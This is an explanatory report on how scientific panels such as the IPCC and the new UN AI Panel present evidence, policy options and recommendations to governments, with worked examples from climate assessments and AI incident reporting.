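# Policy options from independent scientific panels and their use in international and domestic AI policy

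## What a scientific panel can give governments

A scientific panel is a group of experts appointed by governments or an international organisation to review the research on a public problem and report on it. The UN General Assembly set up an early example, the Scientific Committee on the Effects of Atomic Radiation, in 1955. The best-known panel, the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), dates from 1988. Panels on biodiversity (2012) and on chemicals, waste and pollution (2025) followed. *Foundations of Scientific Consensus for International Cooperation* (Velasco, Fournier-Tombs and colleagues, 2025), written for the United Nations University, briefly recounts this history.

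In August 2025 the UN General Assembly created the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (the UN AI Panel), a group of 40 experts. Its mandate is to produce work that is policy-relevant but not prescriptive. The panel released a Preliminary Report on 1 July 2026, which the United Nations (2026) presented as an evidence base for global policy. Its first comprehensive report is due in 2027. A separate group of experts, led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, writes the International AI Safety Report.

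Panels that may inform a decision but may not tell governments which decision to take are usually described as "policy-relevant but not prescriptive". This formula still allows a panel to offer non-binding policy options, which go further than a summary of research but stop short of an instruction to act. It is an open question whether such options, if drawn up by independent scientists, can help states make AI policy, both in negotiations with each other and at home.

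### Evidence, options and recommendations

An evidence assessment is a panel's synthesis of existing research on a question, including its confidence and disagreements, but not what to do. A policy option is a possible government action that the panel presents alongside alternatives, describing their expected effects, costs and uncertainties without choosing among them. A recommendation, or policy prescription, is a statement that a government should take a particular action.

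Readers often blur these categories. *International AI safety report 2026*, a web page that Australia's Department of Industry, Science and Resources revised in June 2026, states that Bengio's group makes no specific policy recommendations. But the International Institute for Sustainable Development (IISD) headlined its news item on the same publication *Expert Report Identifies AI Risks, Recommends Solutions*. Both descriptions are defensible, because experts can favour a general practice, such as layering several safeguards, without telling any government to pass a law. However, a minister who saw only the headline would wrongly expect specific policy recommendations.

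The US Government Accountability Office (GAO), the audit arm of Congress, produces both options and recommendations. The 2021 edition of GAO's *Technology Assessment Design Handbook* describes options as a list of actions that policymakers could take at their own discretion, and the list need not be complete. Recommendations ask specific agencies to act. After reviewing how federal agencies buy AI, GAO recommended that the departments of Defense, Homeland Security and Veterans Affairs and the General Services Administration require officials to collect lessons from those purchases systematically. All four agreed. GAO routinely follows up its recommendations and publishes their status, which it can do because each is addressed to a specific body that can answer yes or no. The effect of options is harder to track because a legislature can adopt none of them without having refused anything.

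Mandatory reporting of serious AI incidents makes a good test case. IISD lists incident reporting among the practices that Bengio's group highlighted, as a way to gather more evidence. No panel wrote the texts below. They are illustrations of form, and the judgements in them are only plausible ones. An evidence assessment might run:

> Public records of AI incidents come mainly from press coverage and voluntary disclosure. Companies hold logs that outsiders cannot see, so public counts understate the number of serious incidents by an unknown amount (high confidence). Panel members disagree on how much aviation's experience with mandatory reporting applies to AI.

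Policy options are conditional on a goal. They describe the effects, costs and uncertainties of several actions a government could take if, for example, it wanted a regulator to learn of serious failures early enough to stop them spreading.

| Action | Expected effect | Costs | Main uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|
| A. Companies must report serious incidents to the regulator, in confidence, by a deadline | The regulator sees failures that companies would otherwise keep to themselves | Compliance work for companies; public staff to read and follow up reports | Whether companies notice incidents, and whether they report borderline ones |
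| B. Companies may report, and the law shields those that do | More reports than now, from the more willing companies | Little for companies; weaker legal claims for people whom the incident harmed | How strong the shield must be before companies use it |
| C. Anyone may file an incident in a public database | Users and journalists add cases that companies miss | Staff to weed out false and duplicate entries; some exposure of security flaws | What share of serious incidents outsiders can observe at all |

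Which option is best depends on the goal. If the goal were instead to let people harmed by an AI system find out what happened, confidentiality would go from a strength of A to its main defect, and C would look better. The panel can work out what follows from a goal, but the goal itself has to come from somebody with a mandate to choose it.

A recommendation would be one sentence: "The legislature should require AI developers to report serious incidents to the regulator within ten days." It adds to the table a judgment about how much the benefits are worth. Suppose this requirement, option A, would alert the regulator to 80 of every 100 serious incidents for $10 million a year, and option B would alert it to 50 for $2 million. The extra 30 incidents cost $8 million, or about $267,000 each. Whether that is worth paying depends on how much the government values early warning against the burden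 on companies, which data on incidents cannot settle. Experts who recommend A have decided that it is worth paying, usually without stating the figure.

### Brokers and mapmakers

Roger Pielke, a political scientist, gave this division of labour its standard vocabulary in a 2007 book, *The Honest Broker*. Pielke, in *Making sense of science in policy and politics*, a later online introduction to the book, describes four roles as ideal types:

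- The pure scientist does research and stays out of its use. Pielke doubts that many such people exist, since funders expect relevance.
- The science arbiter answers factual questions that a decision maker puts. A regulator might ask how reliably a company's logs reveal that its model has failed.
- The issue advocate tries to narrow the choice, often to a single outcome. A scientist who campaigns for option A is one.
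- The honest broker of policy alternatives clarifies the range of choice, and sometimes widens it. Pielke's comparison is a travel website, which shows customers where they could go and leaves them to pick.

The roles come from a two-by-two grid. One axis concerns the role of experts in a democracy, as a review in American Scientist explains. In the view that Pielke names after James Madison, experts are one more interest group and use their knowledge to support a cause. In the view named after the political scientist E. E. Schattschneider, experts clarify the choices and others make them. The second axis concerns whether scientific knowledge flows one way, from researchers to users, or users help to shape it. The honest broker combines Schattschneider's view of democracy with the view that users help to shape scientific knowledge.

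Pielke accepts open advocacy, which any democracy needs, but objects to the "stealth issue advocate", who pushes a preferred policy while posing as a pure scientist or an arbiter. In the reporting example, a stealth advocate would write the evidence assessment so that only A seemed reasonable. Pielke also thinks that committees should do the arbitration and brokering, because any one expert has biases and knows only part of the subject. This argument supports using panels, but it assumes that their members do not share the same biases.

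The comparison with a travel website is limited because the website's customers already know where they want to go, while governments may not. *Cartography of pathways* (2015), by the economist Ottmar Edenhofer, who co-chaired the IPCC's working group on cutting emissions, and the philosopher Martin Kowarsch, starts from cases where the goals are not settled. Edenhofer and Kowarsch reject both the "technocratic" model, in which experts recommend goals and means, and the "decisionist" model, in which politicians fix the goals and experts supply value-free facts about how to reach them. They argue that such facts do not exist in policy work, because words such as "risk", "efficiency" and "vulnerability" describe and evaluate at once.

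Their alternative, taken from the pragmatist philosopher John Dewey, is to judge goals and means together by their practical consequences. Researchers and the people affected by the problem first frame it, in more than one way if the framing is disputed. Then they list possible means and trace what each would do, including side effects on goals that nobody had mentioned at the start. They may change the goal in light of what they find. After a government has acted, researchers study what happened, and the next assessment starts from their findings.

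Edenhofer and Kowarsch illustrate this with a hypothetical about climate. Governments want to keep warming below 2°C at the lowest cost, and a carbon tax with subsidies for renewables seems to achieve this, partly through a large expansion of bioenergy. But growing the crops changes land use, which releases more greenhouse gas, and it can raise food prices. Governments then have to add food security to their goals, and they may need to reconsider the 2°C goal itself. An AI panel could encounter a similar problem. If some companies responded to a reporting requirement by keeping fewer logs so that they had less to report, the government would have to weigh a new goal, good internal records, against its original one.

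The panel gives governments several policy pathways, each combining goals and means, and sets out the consequences, uncertainties and value assumptions of each. Experts need to agree only on whether the analysis of each pathway is sound. Politicians choose among the pathways, and the experts revise them as they learn more. This goes further than Pielke's model, in which an honest broker lays out the choices but has no explicit step for revisiting the goals.

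Mapping policy options this way is also a lot of work, as Edenhofer and Kowarsch admit. Many governments do not want experts to evaluate their policies, and there is little research on how existing climate policies have turned out. The case for the model rests on philosophy and on a few IPCC chapters that partly follow it, and nobody has shown that such maps change decisions.

### Who chooses the options?

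The main objection to panels listing policy options is that choosing the list gives a panel power over the decision. Schattschneider, after whom Pielke named the honest broker's side of the grid, wrote in 1960 that the "definition of the alternatives is the supreme instrument of power". Edenhofer and Kowarsch quote the line even though it counts against their own approach. In the reporting example, the panel's table might leave out a licence that a company would lose after a serious incident, or a decision to do nothing. Lawmakers who work from the table may never discuss either.

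Climate scenarios show how a panel can influence policy without intending to. Many of the low-warming pathways in the IPCC's 2014 assessment relied on bioenergy with carbon capture, a method of removing carbon dioxide from the air that nobody had used at anything near that scale. The IPCC did not recommend the method, but the models made it look available, and national planners began to include it in their own scenarios. *The IPCC and the new map of science and politics* (Beck and Mahony, 2018) concludes that an assessment can bring some options into consideration while obscuring others. A companion article, *Politics of anticipation*, calls this a "world-making" power. The evidence in these papers is stronger in showing that government plans followed the modelled pathways than in showing that the pathways caused them, since planners who had promised to limit warming had their own reasons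 to want such a technology.

Cost estimates also contain value judgements, though these are harder to see. At a discount rate of 1% a year, a harm of $100 million that will fall fifty years from now counts as about $61 million today. At 5%, it counts as less than $9 million. Spending $30 million now to prevent that harm is therefore worthwhile at the lower rate but not at the higher one, and the choice of rate is partly a judgement about what people today owe to future generations. Leaving out benefits that are hard to measure can also affect which option looks best. Compliance costs are easier to count than the value of an early warning, and a table that includes only the costs will tend to favour doing less.

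Some critics conclude that the honest broker is a fiction. *From Honest Brokers to Thoughtful Partisans?*, an essay from the Society for Social Studies of Science, holds that all analysis serves some constituency. It argues instead for the political scientist Charles Lindblom's "thoughtful partisan", an analyst who admits to taking a side and still tries to help solve the shared problem.

Defenders of option-writing respond that panels should cover a wide range of options, state their criteria and record dissent. Edenhofer and Kowarsch want policymakers and other stakeholders to help select the pathways, which should reflect goals and values in real political dispute. GAO tells its staff to start from an objective that favours no course of action and to document what they have left out. It suggests comparing options on dimensions such as cost, legal implications, effects on different groups,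 time frames and unintended consequences. It forbids a single overall ranking, which would require analysts to choose how much weight to give each dimension. Recording dissent matters most for estimates of the options' effects. If three members of a panel think that companies will hide incidents under option A and the rest disagree, readers need to see both views rather than an average.

This procedure deals fairly well with concealment, because a reader who can see the discount rate can change it, and one who can see that licensing was out of scope can ask for it to be analysed. It does less about bias in how options are selected. No panel can analyse everything, so somebody has to cut the list, and policymakers who help to cut it can keep out options that embarrass them. Recorded dissent covers only the views of people who took part. The claim that a published list has political effects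 is also true, and the procedure does not change that.

That objection applies equally to the other products. Someone has to choose the questions for an evidence assessment, and a recommendation leaves out the alternatives that were rejected. If panels refuse to list options, ministries and lobbyists will list them anyway, with less disclosure. The objection therefore justifies regulating how panels write options, but not stopping them from doing so.

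### How text that binds nobody reaches a state

A panel's output has no legal force of its own, so it has an effect only if someone with authority uses it. In this report, "uptake" means any traceable use of a panel's output by a state, whether in a treaty, a negotiated text, a law, a budget or an agency's rules.

International negotiation is the most familiar route. Delegates who distrust each other's numbers can sometimes accept a panel's. Velasco and colleagues describe the IPCC's assessments as the scientific foundation of the 2015 Paris Agreement, although they don't show how the assessments shaped it. Parties to a treaty can also put questions to a panel, as governments under the ozone treaty do when they ask what a particular change would cost. Such a request leaves a record that somebody wanted the answer, which later helps in judging whether the answer mattered.

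Domestically, a legislature can write a panel's finding or option into a statute, and some statutes require ministers to respond publicly to their advisers. Panels can also influence rules less visibly, through agencies. The UN's radiation committee sets no standards, but the International Atomic Energy Agency uses its findings to shape safety standards, which national regulators draw on when they write binding rules. Velasco and colleagues argue that the committee has kept its scientific authority for nearly seventy years because it assesses the science and leaves regulation to others. However, it depends entirely on those other bodies to act on its findings.

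Courts can give a panel's text more force than its writers intended. In 2019 the Dutch Supreme Court upheld an order, won by the environmental group Urgenda, that the Netherlands cut its greenhouse gas emissions to at least 25% below 1990 levels by the end of 2020. The figure goes back to the IPCC's 2007 assessment, which said that developed countries as a group would need to make cuts of 25 to 40% if the world wanted to stabilise greenhouse gases at 450 parts per million. The court, which also relied on later decisions of climate conferences, turned the bottom of that conditional range into a legal minimum for one state.

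### Kinds of use

Uptake in this sense can mean very different things. Carol Weiss, a sociologist who studied what US officials did with research, distinguished seven meanings of "use" in *The Many Meanings of Research Utilization* (1979). Later writers usually work with three. Use is instrumental when officials apply a finding directly to a decision, for instance when a ministry copies option A into a bill. Use is conceptual when research changes how officials understand the problem. For example, officials who thought AI safety meant testing before release might read a panel's work and start to ask what happens after release. Use is symbolic when officials cite research to defend a position they already held, or commission it to delay a decision.

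Reports label the uses of research evidence differently. The William T. Grant Foundation's *Studying the Use of Research Evidence in Policy and Practice* (2015) uses "tactical", "political" and "symbolic" as names for the same kind of use. The National Research Council's *Using Science as Evidence in Public Policy* (2012) distinguishes tactical from symbolic use and adds "imposed" use, where a law requires officials to apply evidence. Imposed use was rare. The council estimated that programmes required to rest on evidence received less than 0.2% of US non-military discretionary spending in 2011.

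The National Research Council concluded from the research that direct application is uncommon. Weiss thought that ideas mostly enter policy gradually, over years, and are often oversimplified or wrong by the time they arrive. Amara, Ouimet and Landry surveyed 833 government officials for *New Evidence on Instrumental, Conceptual, and Symbolic Utilization of University Research* (2004) and found that instrumental, conceptual and symbolic use all played a significant role at the same time. That is somewhat more encouraging, but the officials were describing their own behavior, and the council doubts that people can tell these kinds of use apart in what they do themselves.

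Policy options lend themselves to all three kinds of use. A finished option is close to draft law, so it is easier to use instrumentally than an evidence assessment. An unfamiliar option can change how officials see a problem even if nobody adopts it. A long list of options helps symbolic users, because a minister who already wanted one of them can truthfully say that the scientists listed it.

### What makes a panel's work influential

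*Salience, Credibility, Legitimacy and Boundaries* (Cash, Clark and colleagues, 2002) gives the most widely cited account of why governments act on some assessments and ignore others, based on three attributes of information. Information is credible if its users find it scientifically adequate. It is salient, or relevant, if it bears on a choice they are facing at the time. It is legitimate if they think the process was fair and took their interests into account. Each audience makes these judgements for itself, so a document considered credible in Washington can be considered illegitimate in Nairobi.

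Work that is strong on two of the three can still fail on the third. The Global Biodiversity Assessment of the 1990s had plenty of science behind it, but the parties to the biodiversity convention largely ignored it because they had little interest in the questions it answered. The IPCC had trouble with legitimacy in its early years because participants from developing countries objected that few of their scientists took part. Fixing one weakness can also create another. If a panel brings in policymakers to sharpen its questions, its work becomes more relevant, but outsiders may decide that politics has tainted the science.

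The published version, *Knowledge systems for sustainable development* (2003), cautiously concludes that efforts are more likely to be effective when they strengthen all three attributes at once. It draws on case studies of subjects such as water management, El Niño forecasts and fisheries. These are good evidence that an assessment can fail if it lacks any one attribute. They are weaker evidence for predicting which assessments will succeed, because it is easy to call an assessment relevant once governments have used it.

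Under the framework, a panel faces a tradeoff when deciding whether to produce policy options. Options should be more relevant to governments than evidence because they bear more directly on decisions. But every government can find an option it dislikes, which puts the panel's legitimacy at risk, and estimates of the options' costs usually rest on less research than the underlying science does.

### Why a citation is weak evidence of influence

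Suppose a government passes a reporting law, and its explanatory notes cite a panel that had listed the same measure. The panel may have caused the law. The ministry may instead have already drafted the law and wanted a respectable source to cite, or the ministry and the panel may both have taken the idea from a third source. The National Research Council endorses the view that officials use science more often to reinforce an opinion than to change one, so the second explanation is a common one. Most decisions also involve several people and many inputs besides research. *Experimentation at the interface of science and policy*, a study of how policy pilots influence politicians, measured decision makers' views because an effect on the decisions themselves would have been hard to demonstrate with so many interacting variables.

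For some cases, there is better evidence that a panel influenced a law. Dates can rule out influence, since a panel cannot have caused a bill that predates its work. A threshold or definition that first appears in the panel's text and later in the law is evidence of influence. A draft law that changed after the panel published is stronger evidence, particularly if officials said at the time why they changed it. Comparison with a similar state that lacked the advice would be best, but such a state rarely exists for global panels.

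Citation counts can also understate a panel's influence. The William T. Grant Foundation gives the example of a school district that adopts a curriculum without knowing that research supports it. A government might likewise pick up a panel's idea from a consultant, another country's statute or an industry standard and never cite the panel.

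## Climate options that governments approve line by line

The IPCC's work is unusually well documented. Governments commission its reports, comment on the drafts in writing and negotiate the summaries sentence by sentence. Climate conferences later repeat some of the figures, so readers can often trace a number in a treaty decision back to the table it came from.

In a UN resolution of December 1988, the governments that founded the IPCC asked it to assess climate change and "realistic response strategies", according to Keating's *Q&A* (2026), an explainer for the climate news site Carbon Brief. They also asked for a "comprehensive review and recommendations", including elements of a possible climate treaty, according to *NeurIPS should lead scientific consensus on AI policy* (Bommasani, 2025), which urges AI researchers to copy parts of the IPCC's process. The panel's first assessment, in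 1990, listed possible elements of a treaty. Its later rules require reports to be "neutral with respect to policy", so they now describe options without recommending any.

### From outline to approved summary

Member governments make up the panel itself. They elect a Bureau of scientists to run the work, and volunteer authors write the reports in three working groups, which cover the physical science, impacts and adaptation, and mitigation (cutting emissions). In its written procedures, the IPCC (2018) sets out these steps:

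1. **Scoping.** Experts whom governments, observer organisations and Bureau members have nominated meet to draft an outline. Governments then decide whether to go ahead, and agree the scope, outline, schedule and budget.
2. **Author selection.** Governments and observer organisations propose names. The Bureau chooses from these lists and can add other experts known for their publications. Author teams should cover a range of views and normally include two or more people from developing countries.
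3. **Drafting.** Authors assess existing research. They have to describe competing views that have significant support, and state their confidence in standard terms.
4. **Review.** Outside experts comment on the first draft. Experts and governments comment on the second, with each government sending a single set of comments. The IPCC later publishes the drafts, the comments and the authors' replies.
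5. **Approval.** Government delegates meet the authors and go through the summary for policymakers line by line until they agree on every sentence.
6. **Acceptance.** Governments accept the full report as comprehensive and balanced, without negotiating its wording.

Governments can influence a report long before they argue over its sentences. *Politics of approval*, a book chapter on approval sessions, traces attempts to do so back to the election of the Bureau and the approval of the outline. Delegates often receive the final draft of the summary only a day, and sometimes only an hour, before the session opens.

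The authors' power at the approval meeting is less formal than descriptions of the process often imply. An IPCC factsheet (2021) says their participation ensures that changes are scientifically robust and consistent with the full report. The procedures state only that chapter lead authors "should be consulted" on consistency, and give them no written veto. In practice, authors can refuse a change by saying that nothing in their chapter supports it. This objection carries weight because approval is supposed to certify that the summary matches the chapters.

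That check guards against false statements but does little to stop deletions. If a draft makes ten accurate points and delegates strike out three, the remaining seven are still consistent with the chapters. An author can object that the summary is less useful, but not that it contradicts the science.

### What an option looks like

The best-known example of IPCC options is a chart in the summary of the 2022 mitigation report, with a bar for each of several dozen ways to reduce emissions, such as solar power, electric cars and protecting forests. The length of each bar shows how much the option could cut emissions in 2030, and colours divide it into cost bands, from cuts that save money to those that cost $100 to $200 a tonne. The cost is the extra lifetime cost compared with the technology the option replaces. For example, a wind farm that avoids a million tonnes of carbon dioxide a year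 at $20 a tonne costs $20 million a year more than the alternative.

The summary concludes that options costing $100 a tonne or less could cut global emissions by at least half of their 2019 level by 2030. Emissions in 2019 were equivalent to about 59 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide, so half is roughly 30 billion tonnes. Options costing less than $20 a tonne make up more than half of the potential cut. Solar and wind could each cut emissions by around 4 billion tonnes, while nuclear power and carbon capture could each cut them by less than 1 billion.

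The chart gives more detail on costs and effects than most policy documents, and it comes with warnings about how to read it. Each bar is a separate estimate, so the bars do not simply add up. For example, an electric car avoids more emissions if the electricity is already clean, but an extra wind farm avoids less if other wind farms have already replaced the coal.

However, these are options for technology and land use, and most are not yet policy options. The chart can show a minister that solar power is cheap, but not whether to build more of it through a subsidy, an auction or a carbon tax. The report discusses such policies elsewhere, but without a comparable chart of what each would cost and achieve. The bars also show global totals and no individual countries, which probably made the chart easier for governments to approve.

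### What governments removed in Berlin

In April 2014, governments met in Berlin to approve the summary of the previous mitigation report. The draft included figures that sorted countries into the World Bank's four income groups. The figures showed that much of the recent growth in emissions came from upper-middle-income countries, a group that included China and Brazil.

The income grouping mattered because governments were also negotiating what became the Paris Agreement. The 1992 climate convention had put the heavier obligations on a fixed list of industrialised countries, and by 2014 governments disagreed about whether to keep that division. A chart in an approved IPCC summary that singled out upper-middle-income countries could have helped those who wanted to replace it. After several developing countries objected, the delegates removed the income-group figures and the accompanying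 text. The material stayed in the longer technical summary and the chapters, which governments do not edit line by line.

Three groups of the report's authors discussed the episode in *Science* that July. In *Getting serious about categorizing countries*, David Victor, Reyer Gerlagh and Giovanni Baiocchi regretted the loss of information that policymakers needed and called for better-grounded ways to group countries. In *Political implications of data presentation*, Navroz Dubash, Marc Fleurbaey and Sivan Kartha replied that no grouping is neutral and that authors should expect governments to care about it. In *Mapmakers and navigators, facts and values*, Edenhofer, the working group's co-chair, and Jan Minx defended government approval, arguing that it gives governments a stake in the findings and that the full evidence remained available in the underlying report.

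Dubash and colleagues have a good point about the figures. China overtook the United States in annual carbon dioxide emissions in about 2006, but in 2010 the average person in China still emitted less than half as much as the average American. Charts of total and per-person emissions would both be accurate, but would suggest different conclusions about who should act. Showing several groupings would have been fairer than showing one, but it might not have satisfied the delegates, who could have objected to each chart. Edenhofer and Minx's defence is also true, but it helps mainly specialists, since few ministers read a technical summary.

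Robert Stavins, an economist who helped lead the chapter on international agreements, wrote an open letter complaining that delegates at the same session had also deleted almost 75% of the summary's text on international cooperation. He said text could pass only if it made no government uncomfortable.

### An option that came out of the models

Governments can remove an option from a summary, but modellers can also add one without anyone having chosen it. Beck and Mahony made this criticism of bioenergy with carbon capture in the 2014 assessment. Power stations using this method burn crops, which absorb carbon dioxide as they grow, and store the resulting gas underground.

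The method was central to the assessment. *Betting on negative emissions* (2014), by Sabine Fuss and colleagues, counted 116 scenarios consistent with keeping warming below 2°C. In 101 of them, the world had to remove more carbon dioxide than it emitted at some point after 2050, and most of those 101 relied on this method to do so.

This result follows partly from how the models work. A typical model calculates the cheapest way to meet a temperature goal over the century, and discounts future costs. If removing a tonne of carbon dioxide in 2080 will cost $200, a discount rate of 5% a year reduces that to about $11 in 2020, so the model's pathway will tend to involve emitting now and removing later. At 2% the cost counts as about $61, and many cuts available today become cheaper than waiting. In a 2019 study, Johannes Emmerling and colleagues found that, with a limit of 1,000 billion tonnes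 on total emissions, lowering the rate from 5% to 2% reduced the temporary overshoot of that limit from 46% to 16%.

The scenarios assumed such large removals of carbon dioxide that the 2°C goal looked easier to reach than anyone had shown it to be. In *The trouble with negative emissions* (2016), Kevin Anderson and Glen Peters went further than Beck and Mahony, calling reliance on these technologies an unjust and high-stakes gamble. If the removals don't happen, people later in the century will face the warming without having chosen the risk.

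Modellers reply that a scenario describes what would follow from certain assumptions, and that they never recommended carbon capture. They can also point to the 2014 summary, which reported that many models could not produce a scenario likely to stay below 2°C without carbon capture. In the models that could, excluding it raised the cost by a median of 138%.

Detlef van Vuuren and colleagues (2018) found that changes in diet, faster electrification and deeper cuts in other greenhouse gases could greatly reduce the need for bioenergy with carbon capture, although some carbon removal was still necessary. The IPCC's special report on 1.5°C, also published in 2018, showed four illustrative pathways. One used no bioenergy with carbon capture, while another used it to remove about 1,200 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide by 2100.

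The four pathways are a good answer to the criticism, but the criticism was also partly right. The pathways show that a government could rely less on future removal if it cut energy demand sooner. Researchers could have explored more low-demand pathways before 2014, giving readers of that assessment a wider choice. Bioenergy with carbon capture became the standard option without any government having to ask for it, so the people who select scenarios need as much scrutiny as the delegates who edit summaries.

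### Can the panel judge its members' past policies?

Richard Tol, an economist who has worked on several IPCC reports and often criticises the panel, sees a different weakness. In *The IPCC and the challenge of ex post policy evaluation* (2022), he argues that governments will accept criticism of their plans but not of their past policies. A warning that a plan is too weak does limited harm because governments can still change the plan. A finding that a past subsidy wasted money embarrasses the officials who introduced it, whose colleagues approve the summary.

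Tol supports this with four cases. The IPCC's scenarios assume that incomes converge and that no wars occur. Governments of developing countries, a majority on the panel, would not welcome scenarios in which their economies stagnate. In the 1990s, a chapter on the costs of climate change valued risks to life by what people would pay to avoid them, which gave lower values in poorer countries. India and others objected, and the panel distanced itself from the chapter in the summary. Another case is the text that delegates cut in Berlin, which summarised research on why binding emission targets are so hard to negotiate. Later in 2014, governments gave up trying to agree such targets.

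The fourth case concerns studies of policies that governments have tried. One found that 70% of households that bought a subsidised electric vehicle would have bought one without the subsidy. Another compared carbon taxes in five countries and found that Finland's had cut emissions, while those of Sweden, Norway, Denmark and the Netherlands had not. Tol objects that the 2022 mitigation report largely omitted such research from its estimates of the costs of cutting emissions.

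Tol also compares 24 models from the IPCC's scenario database with five studies of real carbon prices. Three of the five studies found that each dollar of tax per tonne cuts emissions by about 0.12%, so a $50 tax would cut them by roughly 6%. Twenty-one of the 24 models predicted a larger effect. If Tol is right, the IPCC has made climate policy look cheaper than it is. That would also cast doubt on the 2022 chart of options, because most of its costs are estimates made in advance.

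The evidence for political interference is uneven. The dispute over the value of a life was partly ethical, and governments had good reason to resist a method that valued lives in poor countries less. Research on past policies was also new, and by Tol's account the first evaluation of a carbon tax appeared only in 2011. Tol prefers three of the five studies, but the other two found larger effects. Tol acknowledges in a footnote that the 2022 report's policy chapter did review evaluations of carbon pricing and concluded that most schemes had reduced emissions.

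In the 2022 summary, governments also approved an estimate that climate policies were avoiding several billion tonnes of emissions a year. This is evidence against the claim that the panel cannot assess past policy at all. However, the estimate was favourable and named no government, so it is consistent with a narrower version of Tol's argument, that the panel can report success or a collective shortfall but struggles to identify a particular country's failure.

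Governments tolerate the most candour about the future, which helps a panel assess policy options. But the best evidence about an option is usually how it worked where it was tried, and a summary that doesn't name failures will leave out some of that evidence. Tol would move control of the IPCC from foreign and environment ministries to research ministries, funding agencies or national academies. These bodies have less to lose from an unwelcome finding, but also less power to act on one. Tol accepts that the IPCC needed political support in its early years, but thinks it has now secured that support.

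### From a request in Paris to numbers in Dubai

The clearest case of international uptake began with a request from governments. Keating notes that the IPCC's fifth assessment, completed in 2014, has received credit for informing the Paris Agreement's goal of holding warming "well below" 2°C and pursuing efforts to limit it to 1.5°C. The 1.5°C limit owed at least as much to small island states, which had campaigned for it for years. There was little research on 1.5°C when governments adopted it in December 2015, so they invited the IPCC to report in 2018 on the impacts of that much warming and on ways to stay within it.

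Governments approved the summary of the special report in Incheon, South Korea, in October 2018. In pathways that keep warming to 1.5°C with little or no overshoot, carbon dioxide emissions fall by about 45% from 2010 levels by 2030 and reach net zero around 2050. For 2°C, they fall by about 25% by 2030 and reach net zero around 2070. According to the report, warming of 1.5°C would destroy 70 to 90% of the world's warm-water coral reefs, and 2°C would destroy more than 99%.

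Approval did not guarantee political support. At the climate conference in Katowice, Poland, two months later, the United States, Saudi Arabia, Russia and Kuwait refused to let the conference "welcome" the report. The final text welcomed only the report's timely completion and invited countries to use it. The US government had stated in October that accepting the report did not mean endorsing its findings.

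Governments still used the special report. Britain drew on it when adopting a net-zero target in 2019. In Glasgow in 2021, the parties to the Paris Agreement repeated its figures, baseline and dates when they recognised that limiting warming to 1.5°C required cutting carbon dioxide emissions by 45% from 2010 levels by 2030, and reaching net zero around the middle of the century.

In Dubai in 2023 the parties completed the first global stocktake, a review of collective progress that the Paris Agreement requires every five years. Their decision recognised the need to cut greenhouse gas emissions by 43% by 2030 and 60% by 2035, compared with 2019, and to reach net zero carbon dioxide by 2050. The percentages match those in a table in the IPCC's synthesis report, published that March. They differ from the Glasgow figure because they include other greenhouse gases and are measured against a later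 year.

The panel almost certainly supplied these numbers. The decision left out the range around the 43% figure, which is the median of modelled pathways that run from 34% to 60%. It also made a result that depends on the models' assumptions read like a single requirement. Most of the pathways minimize global cost and do not address how countries should share the effort fairly.

It is much harder to show that the numbers changed what governments did. "Recognising" a required cut does not oblige governments to make it. The same decision noted that countries' existing pledges would reduce emissions in 2030 by only about 2% from 2019, compared with the 43% it recognised as necessary. It also called on countries to contribute to tripling renewable energy capacity, doubling the rate of improvement in energy efficiency and moving away from fossil fuels. The first two targets came mainly from analysis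 by the International Energy Agency and the International Renewable Energy Agency, which openly advocated them. The IPCC's chart had shown that solar and wind were cheap and could make large cuts, which may have helped, but the decision relied on the panel mainly for the size of the gap, and other bodies provided the most specific proposals for closing it.

### The dispute over the next reports

The second stocktake is due to finish at a climate conference in late 2028, and governments disagree about whether the IPCC's next reports should be ready for it. In January 2024 they agreed to publish the seventh assessment's synthesis report in 2029, but could not agree on when to publish the three working group reports that come before it. They failed again at each of the next four sessions, and for a sixth time in Addis Ababa in October 2026.

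According to Carbon Brief's *Q&A* (2026) on the Addis Ababa meeting, India, Kenya, Russia and Saudi Arabia have been among the loudest supporters of publishing the reports on impacts and mitigation after the stocktake. They argue that developing countries need more time to review them. A climate envoy from a Pacific island state called the delay a "travesty" and blamed a handful of countries. The delegates reduced the choice to four timetables, which Bomzan (2026), in *Suspended 65th session of the IPCC to resume in December*, lists for the Third World Network, a group of non-governmental organisations:

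| Timetable | Physical science | Impacts and adaptation | Mitigation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | May 2028 | July 2028 | September 2028 |
| 2 | May 2028 | September 2028 | February 2029 |
| 3 | May 2028 | April 2029 | July 2029 |
| 4 | April 2028 | July 2028 | October 2028 |

The stocktake's technical phase ends in June 2028. Under all four timetables, only the physical science report would be ready by then, although under the first and fourth all the reports would be ready before the conference. The mitigation report, which contains most of the options, comes last in each. Supporters of a slower schedule reasonably object to the pace, since the IPCC chose the authors only in August 2025 and small delegations have thousands of pages to review. But a delay also suits governments that would prefer a stocktake without a new assessment of how to cut emissions, and it is unclear from the public arguments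 which motive matters more.

The dispute then spread to the budget, because some countries objected to spending plans that seemed to favour a particular timetable. Without a budget for 2027, the IPCC would have had to stop some of its work. Governments met online in early December and agreed a partial budget. The panel's chair, Jim Skea, called it a "severe compromise", according to Carbon Brief's *Q&A* (2026) on the December meeting. More than 30 African countries had warned about poor internet connections and unreliable electricity, and a negotiator from Chad said that fewer than 10 African countries managed to take part. In public, the IPCC emphasised that its work could continue. Robert Vautard, a co-chair of the physical science group, called that account "misleading" because the conditions would be very difficult, according to Carbon Brief's *IPCC 'agrees' 2027 budget, but defers AR7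 timeline talks* (2026).

The governments put off deciding the timetable until a meeting in Singapore in March 2027. Skea had said in April 2026 that the reports could be ready by the end of 2028 only if governments agreed on the timetable before the end of 2026. On that basis, at least one of the reports will probably not be ready for the second stocktake. The stocktake could still use the older assessment, whose options chart uses costs from before 2022 to estimate what was possible by 2030.

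### The American withdrawal

On 7 January 2026 President Trump ordered the United States to withdraw from 66 international bodies, including the IPCC, the biodiversity panel IPBES and the UN climate convention. The memorandum, published in the Federal Register as *Withdrawing the United States From International Organizations, Conventions, and Treaties* (2026), states that membership is contrary to American interests but does not give separate reasons for each body.

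Leaving the convention is a legal process. The US notified the UN on 27 February 2026 that it was withdrawing, effective a year later, according to the UN's official notice to the other parties, *United States of America* (2026). The IPCC has no equivalent procedure. Any member of the UN or the World Meteorological Organization can take part, so a government leaves when it stops attending, nominating authors or paying.

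The US had already done this, as Carbon Brief's *Q&A* (2026) on the withdrawal explains. In March 2025 it missed an IPCC session for the first time. NASA also ended the contract for the staff who supported the mitigation working group, and abolished the job of chief scientist, which the group's American co-chair held. The US gave the IPCC no money in 2025, after providing roughly $67 million over the panel's history, about 30% of all voluntary funding.

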